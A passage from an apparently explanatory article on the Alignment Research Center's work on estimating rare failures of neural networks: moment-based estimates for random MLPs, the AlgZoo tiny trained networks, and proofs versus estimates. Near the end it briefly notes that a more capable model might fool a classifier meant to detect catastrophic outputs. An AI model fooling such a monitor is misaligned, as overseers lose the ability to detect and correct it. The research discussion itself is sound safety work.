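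They start from the known distribution of the inputs and calculate how each layer changes it. For instance, if a neuron's input has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output after a ReLU is about 0.40. They also track how the neurons vary together and add higher-order corrections, called cumulants, for departures from a normal distribution. Tracking more cumulants takes more compute but gives a more accurate estimate if the network is wide enough.

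They proved that, for a fixed number of layers, their best method reaches a given small error faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but their experiments used ReLUs. In networks 256 neurons wide with two hidden layers, the method's squared error was about 1,000 times lower than sampling's for the same compute. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, the version with the most corrections did worse than sampling.

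The advantage was larger for rare events. With about as much compute as drawing 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a typical error below 30%. That many samples would usually include no such event.

A random network's weights are entirely structureless noise, so these results show that estimates can handle the noise that limits the proofs. But a trained network combines noise with structure. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that particular higher-order corrections may matter much more after training, and that the algorithm would need some advice about which to track. ARC hopes to update this advice at each training step, but hasn't yet shown how.

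### Tiny trained networks that nobody understands

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) shows how hard it still is to interpret trained networks. It is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

A network with 10 parameters makes a mistake on about one in 13,000 lists of two numbers. ARC worked out this rate from the weights with a handful of calculations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs. To judge whether it fully understood the network, ARC counted the bits of surprising facts its explanation relied on. Checking whether a weight is positive takes one bit, and checking that two numbers agree to one part in 2,048 takes 11. The total was about 40 bits, which ARC thinks is roughly how much training had to select for. An explanation that relied on many more bits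 would be closer to a list of coincidences.

ARC believes it more or less understands a network with 32 parameters, but not one with 432. The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons and is right on 95.3% of lists of ten numbers. ARC worked out approximately what five of the neurons do. One, for example, tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest. These findings helped ARC build a larger network by hand that is 99% accurate, but they didn't give a good estimate of the original network's accuracy. Most of the other neurons have denser connections, and the approximations are less accurate for more complicated neurons. ARC would regard matching sampling on this network as a major breakthrough.

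### Guarantees or estimates

One objection to ARC's approach is that safety needs guarantees. Attackers don't choose inputs at random, and they may find the few on which the noise adds up. Presuming independence can also produce large errors. ARC gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three events, each with a probability of one in a million. Presuming the events are independent gives the catastrophe a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. If a single cause produces all three, the probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher. Sampling couldn't reveal the mistake unless someone ran millions of inputs. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues could check their estimates against 17 billion samples per network, but that many samples would take far too much compute for a large model.

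However, the proofs so far offer less protection against attackers than the word "guarantee" suggests. They assume the worst about the leftover weights, but they bound only the average accuracy over inputs. A model with a guaranteed accuracy of 95% may fail on one input in 20, and an attacker can search for those inputs. Only a guarantee of 100% rules this out, and it covers just the inputs and the kind of failure that researchers have formally defined.

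The proofs are also loose even for one-layer networks, and the worst-case error grows much faster than the typical error as layers are added. For rare catastrophes, an estimate that is usually within 30% of a two-in-a-million risk would be more useful than a proof that the risk is below one half. Developers could rely on such an estimate only if the method had been accurate on trained networks where they could check it. Methods are still far from meeting that condition, as the 432-parameter network shows.

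Both approaches also need a precise definition of failure. ARC suggests using a classifier built from AI models to detect catastrophic outputs, but accepts that a more capable model might fool the classifier. Nobody has shown either approach working on a frontier model, and ARC says it is "a long way" from being able to train such a model using its estimates.
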